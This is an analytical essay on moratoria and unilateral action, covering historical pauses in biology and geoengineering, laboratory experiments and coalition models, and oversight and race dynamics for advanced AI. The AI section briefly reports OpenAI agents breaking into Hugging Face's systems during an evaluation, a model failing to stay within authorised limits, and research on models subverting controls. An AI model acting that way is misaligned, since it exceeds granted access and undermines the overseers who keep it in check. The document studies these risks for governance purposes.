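This calculation overstates how well partial agreements work, because it assumes that the outsider is no more eager to proceed than anyone else. If one of the five, the enthusiast, instead overestimates the value of every initiative by 1 on average, an initiative worth −1 typically looks neutral to the enthusiast, who approves it half the time.

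| Who obeys the majority rule | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 74.9% |
| The four ordinary actors | 50.7% |
| Only the enthusiast | 49.9% |
| The enthusiast and three others | 18.9% |
| All five | 6.8% |

Binding the enthusiast alone lowers the risk slightly more than binding the other four. But the enthusiast, like the most eager nation in Weitzman's scheme, also has the least reason to join. In the worst case, all five actors promise to obey the vote, but each leaves as soon as it goes against something that actor wants to do. The initiative then goes ahead 74.9 percent of the time, the same as with no rule.

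### Seven attempts at restraint

The table compares seven real attempts to hold back a technology, some by law and some only by request.

| Case | Whom it covered | Penalty for defecting | Known defectors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | All molecular biologists, by request | Colleagues' disapproval | None | Research resumed with safety rules |
| H5N1 flu pause, 2012–13 | The researchers who signed | Colleagues' disapproval | None | Research resumed with funding rules |
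| Rabbit calicivirus, New Zealand, 1997 | Everyone in the country | Fines or prison | Some farmers | The virus spread and the government legalised its use |
| Edited human embryos, China, 2018 | Chinese researchers and clinics | Unclear beforehand | He Jiankui and his team | At least three births, prison terms and a stricter law |
| Iron off Haida Gwaii, 2012 | Governments, plus Canadian dumping law | None internationally; prosecution in Canada | One company | A plankton bloom and an investigation |
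| Make Sunsets' balloons, since 2022 | Governments, but not the American one | None internationally | One company | Mexico announced a ban and launches moved to the United States |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientists and funders, by request | Loss of funding and reputation | None | Research stops short of a living cell |

### Biologists who agreed to wait

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger containment for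 riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned this into formal guidelines in 1976.

Berg later wrote that everybody had observed the pause. He was hardly neutral, but no breach has come to light. The pause had several advantages that later moratoria lacked. The people who requested it were those best placed to do the experiments, so they were giving up their own head start. It lasted only about eight months, and everyone could see how it would end. Few laboratories had the materials, and Stanley Cohen, who had developed one of the first DNA carriers, asked those that wanted it to promise not to use it for certain risky experiments.

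Some people broke formal rules once they existed. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with cells altered by recombinant DNA, without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and had to step down as head of his division. His case suggests that withdrawing funding can punish a scientist who goes abroad to avoid a rule, if he still wants that funding when he returns.

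The flu pause was narrower. In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half the people with confirmed infections but rarely passes from one person to another. In January 2012, after an outcry, 39 flu researchers promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year.

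But the two teams had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, and both published their results during the pause, after an American advisory board dropped its objection to releasing the details. The researchers paused further work on the virus, but their existing methods became public, so the moratorium did little for anyone who thought that knowledge was more dangerous than the next experiment.

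American policy has since relied mostly on restricting funding. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the government stopped paying for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017, the government allowed funding again under a framework that required a special review, but the review panel examined only about three projects over the next few years.

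In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials complained that they had not heard about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them because it had paid for the work itself. A condition attached to grants doesn't cover work that a laboratory pays for with other money.

A broader American policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace it. The order ended federal support for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended such funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. It also directed agencies to add penalties to their grants, including the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. The replacement missed its 120-day deadline, and the suspension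 is the main restraint until agencies adopt one. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, where the existing rules are weakest.

### The farmers' virus

By the 1990s rabbits were ruining sheep pasture in the dry south of New Zealand. Australia had been testing a calicivirus that kills rabbits within days, and in 1995 the virus escaped from an island research station and spread across the mainland. A group of farmers and local authorities asked New Zealand's government for permission to import it. In July 1997 officials refused, partly because they doubted that enough was known about how the virus would behave.

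By late August the virus was killing rabbits in Central Otago. Somebody had smuggled it in, and nobody was convicted of doing so. Farmers were making more of it by putting the organs of dead rabbits through kitchen blenders, then spreading the mixture on bait. The government briefly tried to contain the outbreak, gave up, and within weeks made it legal to spread the virus.

On paper, this rule had better coverage than any other in the table, since it applied to everyone in the country and carried criminal penalties. But it had to restrain thousands of farmers, any of whom could gain a great deal from a piece of infected rabbit small enough to fit in a pocket. The timing suggests that asking for permission may have delayed them. The virus had been loose in Australia for almost two years, but the known outbreak began only after officials refused permission, perhaps because some farmers were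 willing to wait while approval was still possible.

The refusal may have produced a worse release than approval would have. Officials could have chosen the season and the dose, whereas the farmers' home-made bait often contained too little live virus and probably left some rabbits immune instead of dead. This doesn't prove that the officials should have agreed, because the evidence before them was thin and they could hardly give in to everyone who might break the law. But an approver who can't enforce a refusal should compare a supervised release with the unsupervised one that may happen instead.

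### Edited embryos

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade researchers to implant edited embryos, and the organisers of an international summit in 2015 had said it would be irresponsible to do so until it was safe and had broad public support. However, the Chinese guidelines had no clear penalties, and the summit could only make recommendations.

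He expected scientists to be impressed as well as shocked. He had told several researchers abroad about his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none made the plans public. A Chinese court later found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical approval documents. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

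The punishment may have deterred others. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he didn't go ahead. No further births from edited embryos are publicly known. The prison sentence can't be the only reason, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened, which is much safer than editing them.

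The restraint is not secure either. American law stops regulators from considering a trial of edited embryos, but in 2025 several American companies were raising money to develop the technique. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of them, Preventive, had looked for countries that might allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates.

### Iron and balloons

In 2010 the countries belonging to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, asked governments to make sure no climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity took place until it had an adequate scientific basis and its risks had been properly considered. They made an exception for small, controlled scientific studies. Campaigners often call the decision a moratorium, but it isn't legally binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

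Two years later the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust in the Pacific, west of Canada's Haida Gwaii islands. Iron feeds plankton, and the company hoped the plankton would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, so that it could sell carbon credits. The people nearest the project, in the village of Old Massett, had approved it by voting to lend the company about 2.5 million Canadian dollars, but nobody had asked the other countries around the Pacific. Russ George, the businessman behind the plan, dismissed the international agreements as irrelevant to it.

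A large plankton bloom followed, though it is unclear whether the iron helped the salmon. Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013 under a law against dumping at sea, but no prosecution seems to have resulted. That year the parties to another treaty, the London Protocol, agreed on an amendment with binding rules on ocean fertilisation. More than a decade later only a handful had ratified it, far fewer than it needs to take effect.

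These international decisions work best on governments that care about being seen to comply. In January 2009 the German research ministry delayed a German-Indian iron experiment for about two weeks while it checked the project against an earlier decision under the biodiversity convention, but no such ministry oversaw Russ George.

Make Sunsets is smaller still. In 2022 its founder launched two balloons from Mexico without asking the government. They carried a little sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective sulphate particles. Mexico, which belongs to the convention, announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. The company then launched from the United States and kept selling "cooling credits". In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities, but the company was still launching balloons two months later, according to the environmental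 news site Green Prophet.

This example has limited significance because the balloons carry far too little gas to change the climate, and it is doubtful whether they affect biodiversity enough for the 2010 decision to apply. It does show that a company can ignore the wishes of most governments if its own government does nothing. A company that wants governments as customers, such as Stardust, has more reason to stay on good terms with them.

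Governments have not agreed on anything stronger. The United Nations Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither (Lazard 2026, *Planetary Power*).

### Mirror life

The proteins in living things are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA is made of right-handed ones. Chemists can make mirror images of some of these molecules, and might one day assemble a *mirror bacterium*. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such an organism could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and many of the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check probably couldn't attack it. It might infect people, animals and plants, and nobody could recall it.

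The group asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. Several members of the group had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves. In 2025 a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, recommended a precautionary global moratorium. For now, the call depends mainly on voluntary restraint.

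The effort to prevent mirror bacteria looks more likely to succeed than most of the other cases. The 2024 group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would need a large, costly project, so a few funders can do much to prevent one. Hardly anyone expects to profit from a living mirror cell. The main dispute is about where research should stop. Mirror molecules might make long-lasting drugs, and the group wants that research to continue. But some chemists hope to build a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome would be very useful for producing such drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

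As the work gets easier, a moratorium could cover a shrinking share of the people able to do it, even if nobody breaks a promise. Suppose the five actors in the earlier example, with no enthusiast among them, all obey a majority rule. If five more actors acquire the means and stay outside the rule, the chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead rises from 3.1 to 59 percent. Supporters of a moratorium on mirror life therefore need to reach people who aren't yet able to break it, including some who may not be biologists yet.

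### What the record leaves out

Three of the seven attempts have no known defectors, but this is a poor estimate of how often moratoria succeed, because a scientist who reads a warning and quietly chooses another project leaves no record. Suppose 80 of 100 moratoria held. If the public heard about all 20 failures but only eight of the successes, it would conclude that moratoria usually fail, since 20 of the 28 cases it knew about were failures.

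Secrecy can make a pause look better observed than it was. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting. During the same period, their government was secretly building a large biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, which Russia admitted only in 1992. There is no evidence that Soviet laboratories broke the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, but Western scientists could not have known if they had. The lack of known defectors among academics is therefore almost no evidence that military laboratories observed the pause.

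None of the cases shows that restraint prevented a catastrophe. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many people had feared, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The pause in that research may have prevented nothing except some useful work. The 2012 pause in H5N1 research might have saved millions of lives by preventing a modified flu virus from escaping, but the historical record would look the same if it had prevented nothing.

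The cases are better evidence about who defects. The people who held back mostly depended on grants, journals and colleagues' good opinion, and many had helped write the request. The farmers and the two geoengineering companies needed none of these, could act at little expense, and expected to gain. He Jiankui fits less neatly, because he wanted scientists' approval and thought success would earn it. The pattern is plausible but has not been measured, since there are only a handful of well-known cases, though it agrees with the arithmetic about enthusiasts.

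### Free drivers in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers see every decision, including decisions to hold back. *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested Weitzman's free-driver problem on 144 students in Bologna. Each pair of students represented a country, and the instructions never mentioned the climate.

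In the main part of the experiment, six pairs together set a number representing the amount of cooling. The ideal total was 2 for two pairs, 6 for another two, and 10 for the last two. In each of 15 rounds, every pair received 150 tokens and could buy up to 15 units of cooling at 4 tokens each. It then lost 10 tokens for each unit the total was above or below its ideal. The group as a whole earned most when the total was 6.

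The average total was 9.8. The pairs that wanted 10 supplied 86 percent of the cooling, and they earned 65 percent more than the pairs that wanted 2. The groups earned 82 percent of what they could have earned.

In other sessions the pairs could also undo one another's cooling, the remedy that Heyen and colleagues had analysed. The average total fell to 5.97, almost the ideal, but the groups' earnings fell to 34 percent of the maximum. Pairs wasted tokens cancelling one another's efforts and often misjudged what the others would do. The total was zero or less in about 23 percent of rounds and 15 or more in about 16 percent. Even the pairs that wanted 6 earned less than they had when nobody could undo anything. There were only six groups in each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the versions is large.

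A newer experiment with a different design produced nearly the same total. In *Solar Geoengineering, Free‑Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) put 192 students at the University of Wyoming into groups of three and reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. The three players wanted totals of 2, 6 and 10, and the average total in the basic version was 10.01. When the players had unequal budgets, it fell to 9.15, still far above the ideal of 6.

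The Wyoming players who wanted a total of 10 added only 6.4 units on average, less than the theory predicts, but this doesn't show restraint. The other two players had added about 3.6 between them, for reasons that aren't clear, and the players who wanted 10 brought the total to almost exactly that number, which was also their most profitable choice.

In both experiments the students could choose any amount and earned money for getting what they wanted, so it isn't surprising that they pursued it. No rules or courts restrained them, and they could not cause a disaster. Abatayo and colleagues acknowledge that retaliation outside the game, such as military action, might restrain a real free driver. The results count most against the hope that a country will hold back without an agreement simply because it can see that its neighbours are losing.

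### Paying them not to

People who would lose from an initiative could offer to pay the free driver to hold back. In the Bologna game this should work, because the others lose more from excess cooling than the pairs who want the most cooling gain. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Governing Climate Geoengineering* with 264 students, including 72 from the earlier experiment as a comparison group. A pair could offer tokens to any other pair for keeping to a requested amount of cooling, and the computer transferred the tokens automatically if that pair complied.

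With six pairs, the average total fell only from 9.8 to 9.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many offers were too small to be worth accepting, or so large that the sender would have lost by making them. No single pair could profitably pay enough to change the outcome, so at least two had to make suitable offers at the same time, and each could hope that the others would do so instead.

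A simpler version worked better. The pairs that wanted less cooling chose from a short menu of offers, and the two keenest pairs shared the money equally if both complied. The total fell to 8.2 and earnings rose by 8 percentage points, though payments took place only 28 percent of the time. Real governments would find this harder because they have no computer to guarantee that the money arrives or that the free driver complies. But unlike the pairs in the experiment, they could talk to each other.

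### Agreements that leave people out

Powerful countries may agree to act rather than to hold back. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, divided the world into 22 regions and used climate models to estimate how much cooling each would prefer. They assumed that no small actor could keep cooling the planet against the wishes of the major powers, but that a strong enough coalition could. Because every new member wants its own preferences taken into account, the existing members do best by admitting only as many others as the coalition needs to be strong enough and excluding the rest.

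Treaties on cutting emissions have the opposite problem, because countries can benefit from them without joining. In *Geoengineering by coalition* (2013), a press summary of the research, Caldeira says geoengineering coalitions should stay open to everyone who wants a voice, which he gives as his own view, separate from the technical result.

Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023), in *SRM on the table*, tested the idea in a more detailed model, in which coalitions also decide how much to cut emissions. They grouped the world into 17 regions and required a coalition to have half of the world's economic output before it could cool the planet. Of the possible coalitions, 1,853 met this requirement but would have fallen short if any member left. They checked in one scenario whether these coalitions had a reason to admit anyone else, and none did.

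They also counted how many coalitions were stable, meaning that no member would be better off if the whole coalition collapsed. Only one was stable when cooling was impossible, but between 493 and 666 were stable when it was available, depending on how harmful its side effects were. The chance to control the temperature holds countries together much better than the prospect of cutting emissions, but these coalitions lowered the temperature mostly by spraying. Canada often refused to join hot countries that wanted a lot of cooling, but in this model refusing would not protect it from that cooling if the others had half the world's economic output without it.

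A small coalition can sometimes choose well. Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, in *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, report preliminary results from 1,833 scenarios with coalitions of at most four countries. The best results came from coalitions whose people live, on average, between the equator and about 15 degrees north, and some came close to what the whole world would choose together. Which countries join seems to matter more than how many, presumably because countries near the equator want something closer to what most of the world's people need.

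All three models assume that countries outside the coalition can't spray. Finus and Furini (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, object that this assumption rules out the free driver. They add that Weitzman doesn't say what other countries could do about those that refused his voting rule. The objection is strong if many countries could cool the planet alone, but weaker if Horton and colleagues are right that only the United States and China could continue despite serious opposition. In that case, restraint depends on those two countries. The admission rule also matters. Pezzoli and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rickels and colleagues in which any country may join, and the likely result is an agreement that includes every country.

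In Finus and Furini's model, a climate agreement can restrain outsiders without binding them. Countries find it worthwhile to cool the planet by spraying only if the world's total emission cuts are below a certain level, so the agreement's members can cut their own emissions until nobody, inside or outside, has a reason to spray. They are willing to bear the extra cost if spraying would harm them enough. Members are also deterred from leaving if they expect that the agreement would then fail and somebody would start spraying. But this threat fails if the harm is so great that the remaining members would make the extra cuts anyway to avoid it.

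In the model, all countries are alike, so either all of them want to spray or none do. It therefore can't show how to satisfy one enthusiastic country whose needs are unlike any other's, and meeting the keenest country's demands might be very expensive. The general idea is still useful where defectors are easier to satisfy. New Zealand stopped subsidising rabbit control in the mid-1990s, shortly before the farmers released their virus. If the government had kept paying for poison and fences, fewer farmers might have thought the virus worth smuggling.

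## Who must agree before an advanced AI system is trained or released

Most companies that build advanced AI are not subject to a law comparable to the one the farmers broke when they released rabbit calicivirus. Outsiders can inspect more of these companies' work than they could a year ago, but very few can block any of it. The table orders the main arrangements by the strongest action an objector can take.

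| Arrangement | Most an objector can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters | Comment | Any time |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's expert panel on AGI | Reject a claim about the technology | After OpenAI makes the claim |
| US government review, since June 2026 | Inspect, if the company agrees | Before release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Inspect, and report to a committee of the company's board | Training and deployment |
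| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Inspect, and publish findings | Training, testing and internal use |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | Inspect, fine, restrict or withdraw | Mostly after release |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's safety board | Refuse, on paper | Before joint releases |
| China's registration of AI services | Refuse | Before a public launch |

China has the clearest requirement for permission. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public. But the assessment is mostly about forbidden content, and it doesn't cover a model that a laboratory trains and uses privately.

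### A safety board and an expert panel

OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, set up a joint deployment safety board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using the model in the tests, then confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

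The board's formal power to refuse was stronger than any outside evaluator's is today. But Microsoft's engineers could evidently start a test without the board's approval, whereas a missile crew can't launch without the second officer's key. Both companies also wanted the product to succeed, so neither had much reason to insist on the rule.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI announced it had reached *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. The announcement would have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research and revenue, so OpenAI had a financial reason to make it early. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature claim, but OpenAI could have released the same model whatever the experts concluded. In April 2026 the companies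 revised their deal so that the payments no longer depended on technical progress, which seems to have left the panel with little or nothing to decide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, AI companies have brought in outside researchers to test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

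Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-level access in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer privileges. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report, needs approval to publish.

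OpenAI's version is more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

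In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

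The rule about employees matters because documents may not show that employees object. Challenger's final approvers had plenty of documents but didn't know that the engineers still objected. An engineer with a similar worry at OpenAI may hesitate to raise it with an assessor who has to tell the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition, under which Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This condition protects the company from published rumours, which is a reasonable aim.

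Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but he concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

Both companies choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a partial safeguard: evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has some reason to be lenient. Its power is to publish its findings, which could embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the company decides whether to release it.

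### What governments can require

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for a similar kind of inspection. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed it voluntarily. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method. A company that dislikes one auditor's methods can presumably hire another.

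The board committee could become an effective check on executives because directors can overrule them. But directors owe their duties to the company, not to other people its models might harm.

An earlier order, in June, set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm contrasts this process with the accord, which Trump described as corporate "self-policing". Illinois has gone further than the accord by legally requiring outside audits. This gives auditors a firmer right to inspect, but a bad result stops a release only if someone with more power than the auditor acts on it.

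Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission doesn't license models in advance, so a developer can release one without approval and contest any objections afterward. Intervening after release works tolerably when customers use a model through the company's servers, because the company can switch it off. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people everywhere may already have copies that the developer can't switch off.

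Most of these powers also apply too late to prevent accidents that happen before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. A requirement to approve public releases wouldn't have prevented that. Approving training is harder, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. An approver could instead authorise training in stages and review the results of each stage before allowing the next.

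ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California responded to the incident by suing OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Although a lawsuit comes after the harm, fear of being sued can make a company more careful beforehand.

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision alone and remains free to reverse it. No outside body had refused the release or needed to approve it.

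### When a ban could end

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, proposes a much stronger restriction, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

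These two conditions match the earlier suggestion that experts estimate the risk and affected people decide how much of it to accept. But the statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many must agree, which public must accept the result, or who announces that the conditions are met. Without those details, a project's supporters and opponents could both claim to be following the statement.

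To measure scientific consensus, somebody would have to name the experts in advance, leave out those who would profit, and ask each for the probability that a specific system with a specific safety plan would escape control. The ban might end if, say, 90 percent of them put the risk below 1 percent. Current opinion is far from that threshold. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But that question was about advanced AI in general, so even a very good safety plan for one system might not have changed the answers.

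Agreement among experts would also be weak evidence if they had all relied on the same tests from the same developer. A better standard would have several groups test the system separately. It could also require experts to first show that they can usually predict the results of safety tests on weaker systems. However, the most informative tests would be on systems close to superintelligence, which the ban might forbid anyone to build.

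Public buy-in seems easier to measure, but it is still difficult. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The paper says a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this, but the poll it cites is from 2023 and asked instead whether AI threatens humanity's future. Neither poll shows how many people would accept a system once experts called it safe.

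To measure buy-in, pollsters would describe the proposed system, who would control it, and the experts' estimate of the risk, then ask whether it should go ahead. The result would have to hold for some months, since a single poll taken the week after an impressive demonstration wouldn't be enough. Whose agreement is required matters even more. Suppose ten countries each had an independent 80 percent chance of producing a majority in favour. The project would be allowed only 11 percent of the time if all ten had to agree, but 97 percent if six were enough.

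An earlier letter from the same institute, in March 2023, asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The end date would have been easy to verify, but it did not depend on any improvement in safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes measures short of a ban: embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A single company can begin using embedded evaluators, but the other two measures require rivals to agree.

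### Racing without making a mistake

Better evidence or a vote can correct the honest errors behind the unilateralist's curse. But a competing developer can judge the danger correctly and still go ahead, because it expects another developer to do so first if it waits.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this as a race between two countries or companies to deploy AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. If the system isn't safe, there is a catastrophe that costs *each* of them D. On average,

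leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and, if safe, would be worth 50 to the leader and nothing to the follower. Deploying it costs the leader 10, and each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 40, so both would rather lead. If each would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe instead, their expected losses rise to 370 and 400, and leading is still better by 30.

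If a catastrophe causes a loss of 200, a player does better by leading than by following once V is above 12.5, but deploying is profitable in itself only when V is above 62.5. Between those values, which Tan calls the *suicide region*, players race even though they expect a net loss. A worse catastrophe widens the region by raising its upper limit without changing the lower one. The two players together benefit only when V is above 112.5, since a catastrophe harms them both.

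The model assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys immediately and just as dangerously. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing 10. A player in the suicide region would therefore wait if it were sure that its rival would too. With these payoffs, the players mainly need a reason to trust each other, although Tan writes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. When V is between 62.5 and 112.5, trust is not enough, because a player could profit by breaking the pause even though the two players' combined result would be a loss.

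A player who thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to hurry. If it believes its system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first seems to reduce its expected loss by 10 percent of D, or 20. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so it would rather deploy even a worthless system than let its rival go first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in the reasons the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given for competing, though at most one of them can be right that their own company is the safest.

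Tan proposes two remedies. In the first, a developer deposits money before deploying and loses it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice D, or 400 in the example, to make the leader as cautious as society would want. This seems too high. In his formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but in the scheme he describes, it loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate. A guaranteed loss of 80 would have the same effect. Even so, no company could deposit a fifth of the cost of human extinction, and Tan accepts that the idea works best for disasters that people would survive.

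The other remedy is to share the winnings. In the example, promising the follower 44 percent of the value removes the temptation to deploy before society would want it. But Tan's race is dangerous because the winner gains decisive power over everyone else, and a winner with that much power could refuse to share. Sharing would have to begin earlier, perhaps through joint ownership of the project, while the loser could still respond to a broken promise.

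Competition between today's AI companies is less extreme than in the race model. Several companies have strong AI systems, and no single release has won everything. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and still compete with its existing products. It also had its own reason to hold back, because it would have borne much of the embarrassment and legal risk of a bad release. Its decision to shelve the system is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do if it believed the next system would decide the whole race.

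Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable accident, a "warning shot", would not stop the race. After the Hugging Face attack became known, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access, and six companies signed the accord. The companies have accepted more inspection, but none has left the race.

### When rivals would rather pause

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause can serve a state's own interests. Their model also has two players, but each can either race or pause to make its system completely safe. Racing makes a player more likely to win, but if that player wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the two are equally capable and the outcome depends closely on capability, a player who races against one who pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1. In the harshest version of the model, losing without a catastrophe is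 worth 0, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for everyone.

The table gives a player's average payoff when a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning is good.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Pausing is much better if the rival pauses, but racing is slightly better if the rival races. A mutual pause and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each player expects the other to do. This is true for any C between about 1.6 and 8.9. At lower values, a player would race even if the rival paused, and at higher values, a player would pause even if the rival raced.

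These thresholds change when one state is ahead. Suppose the leading state would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. It would pause at any value of C if its rival did too, because it would probably win anyway. The weaker state would join the pause only if C were above about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. An agreement may therefore need to offer the weaker state something, such as a share of the benefits.

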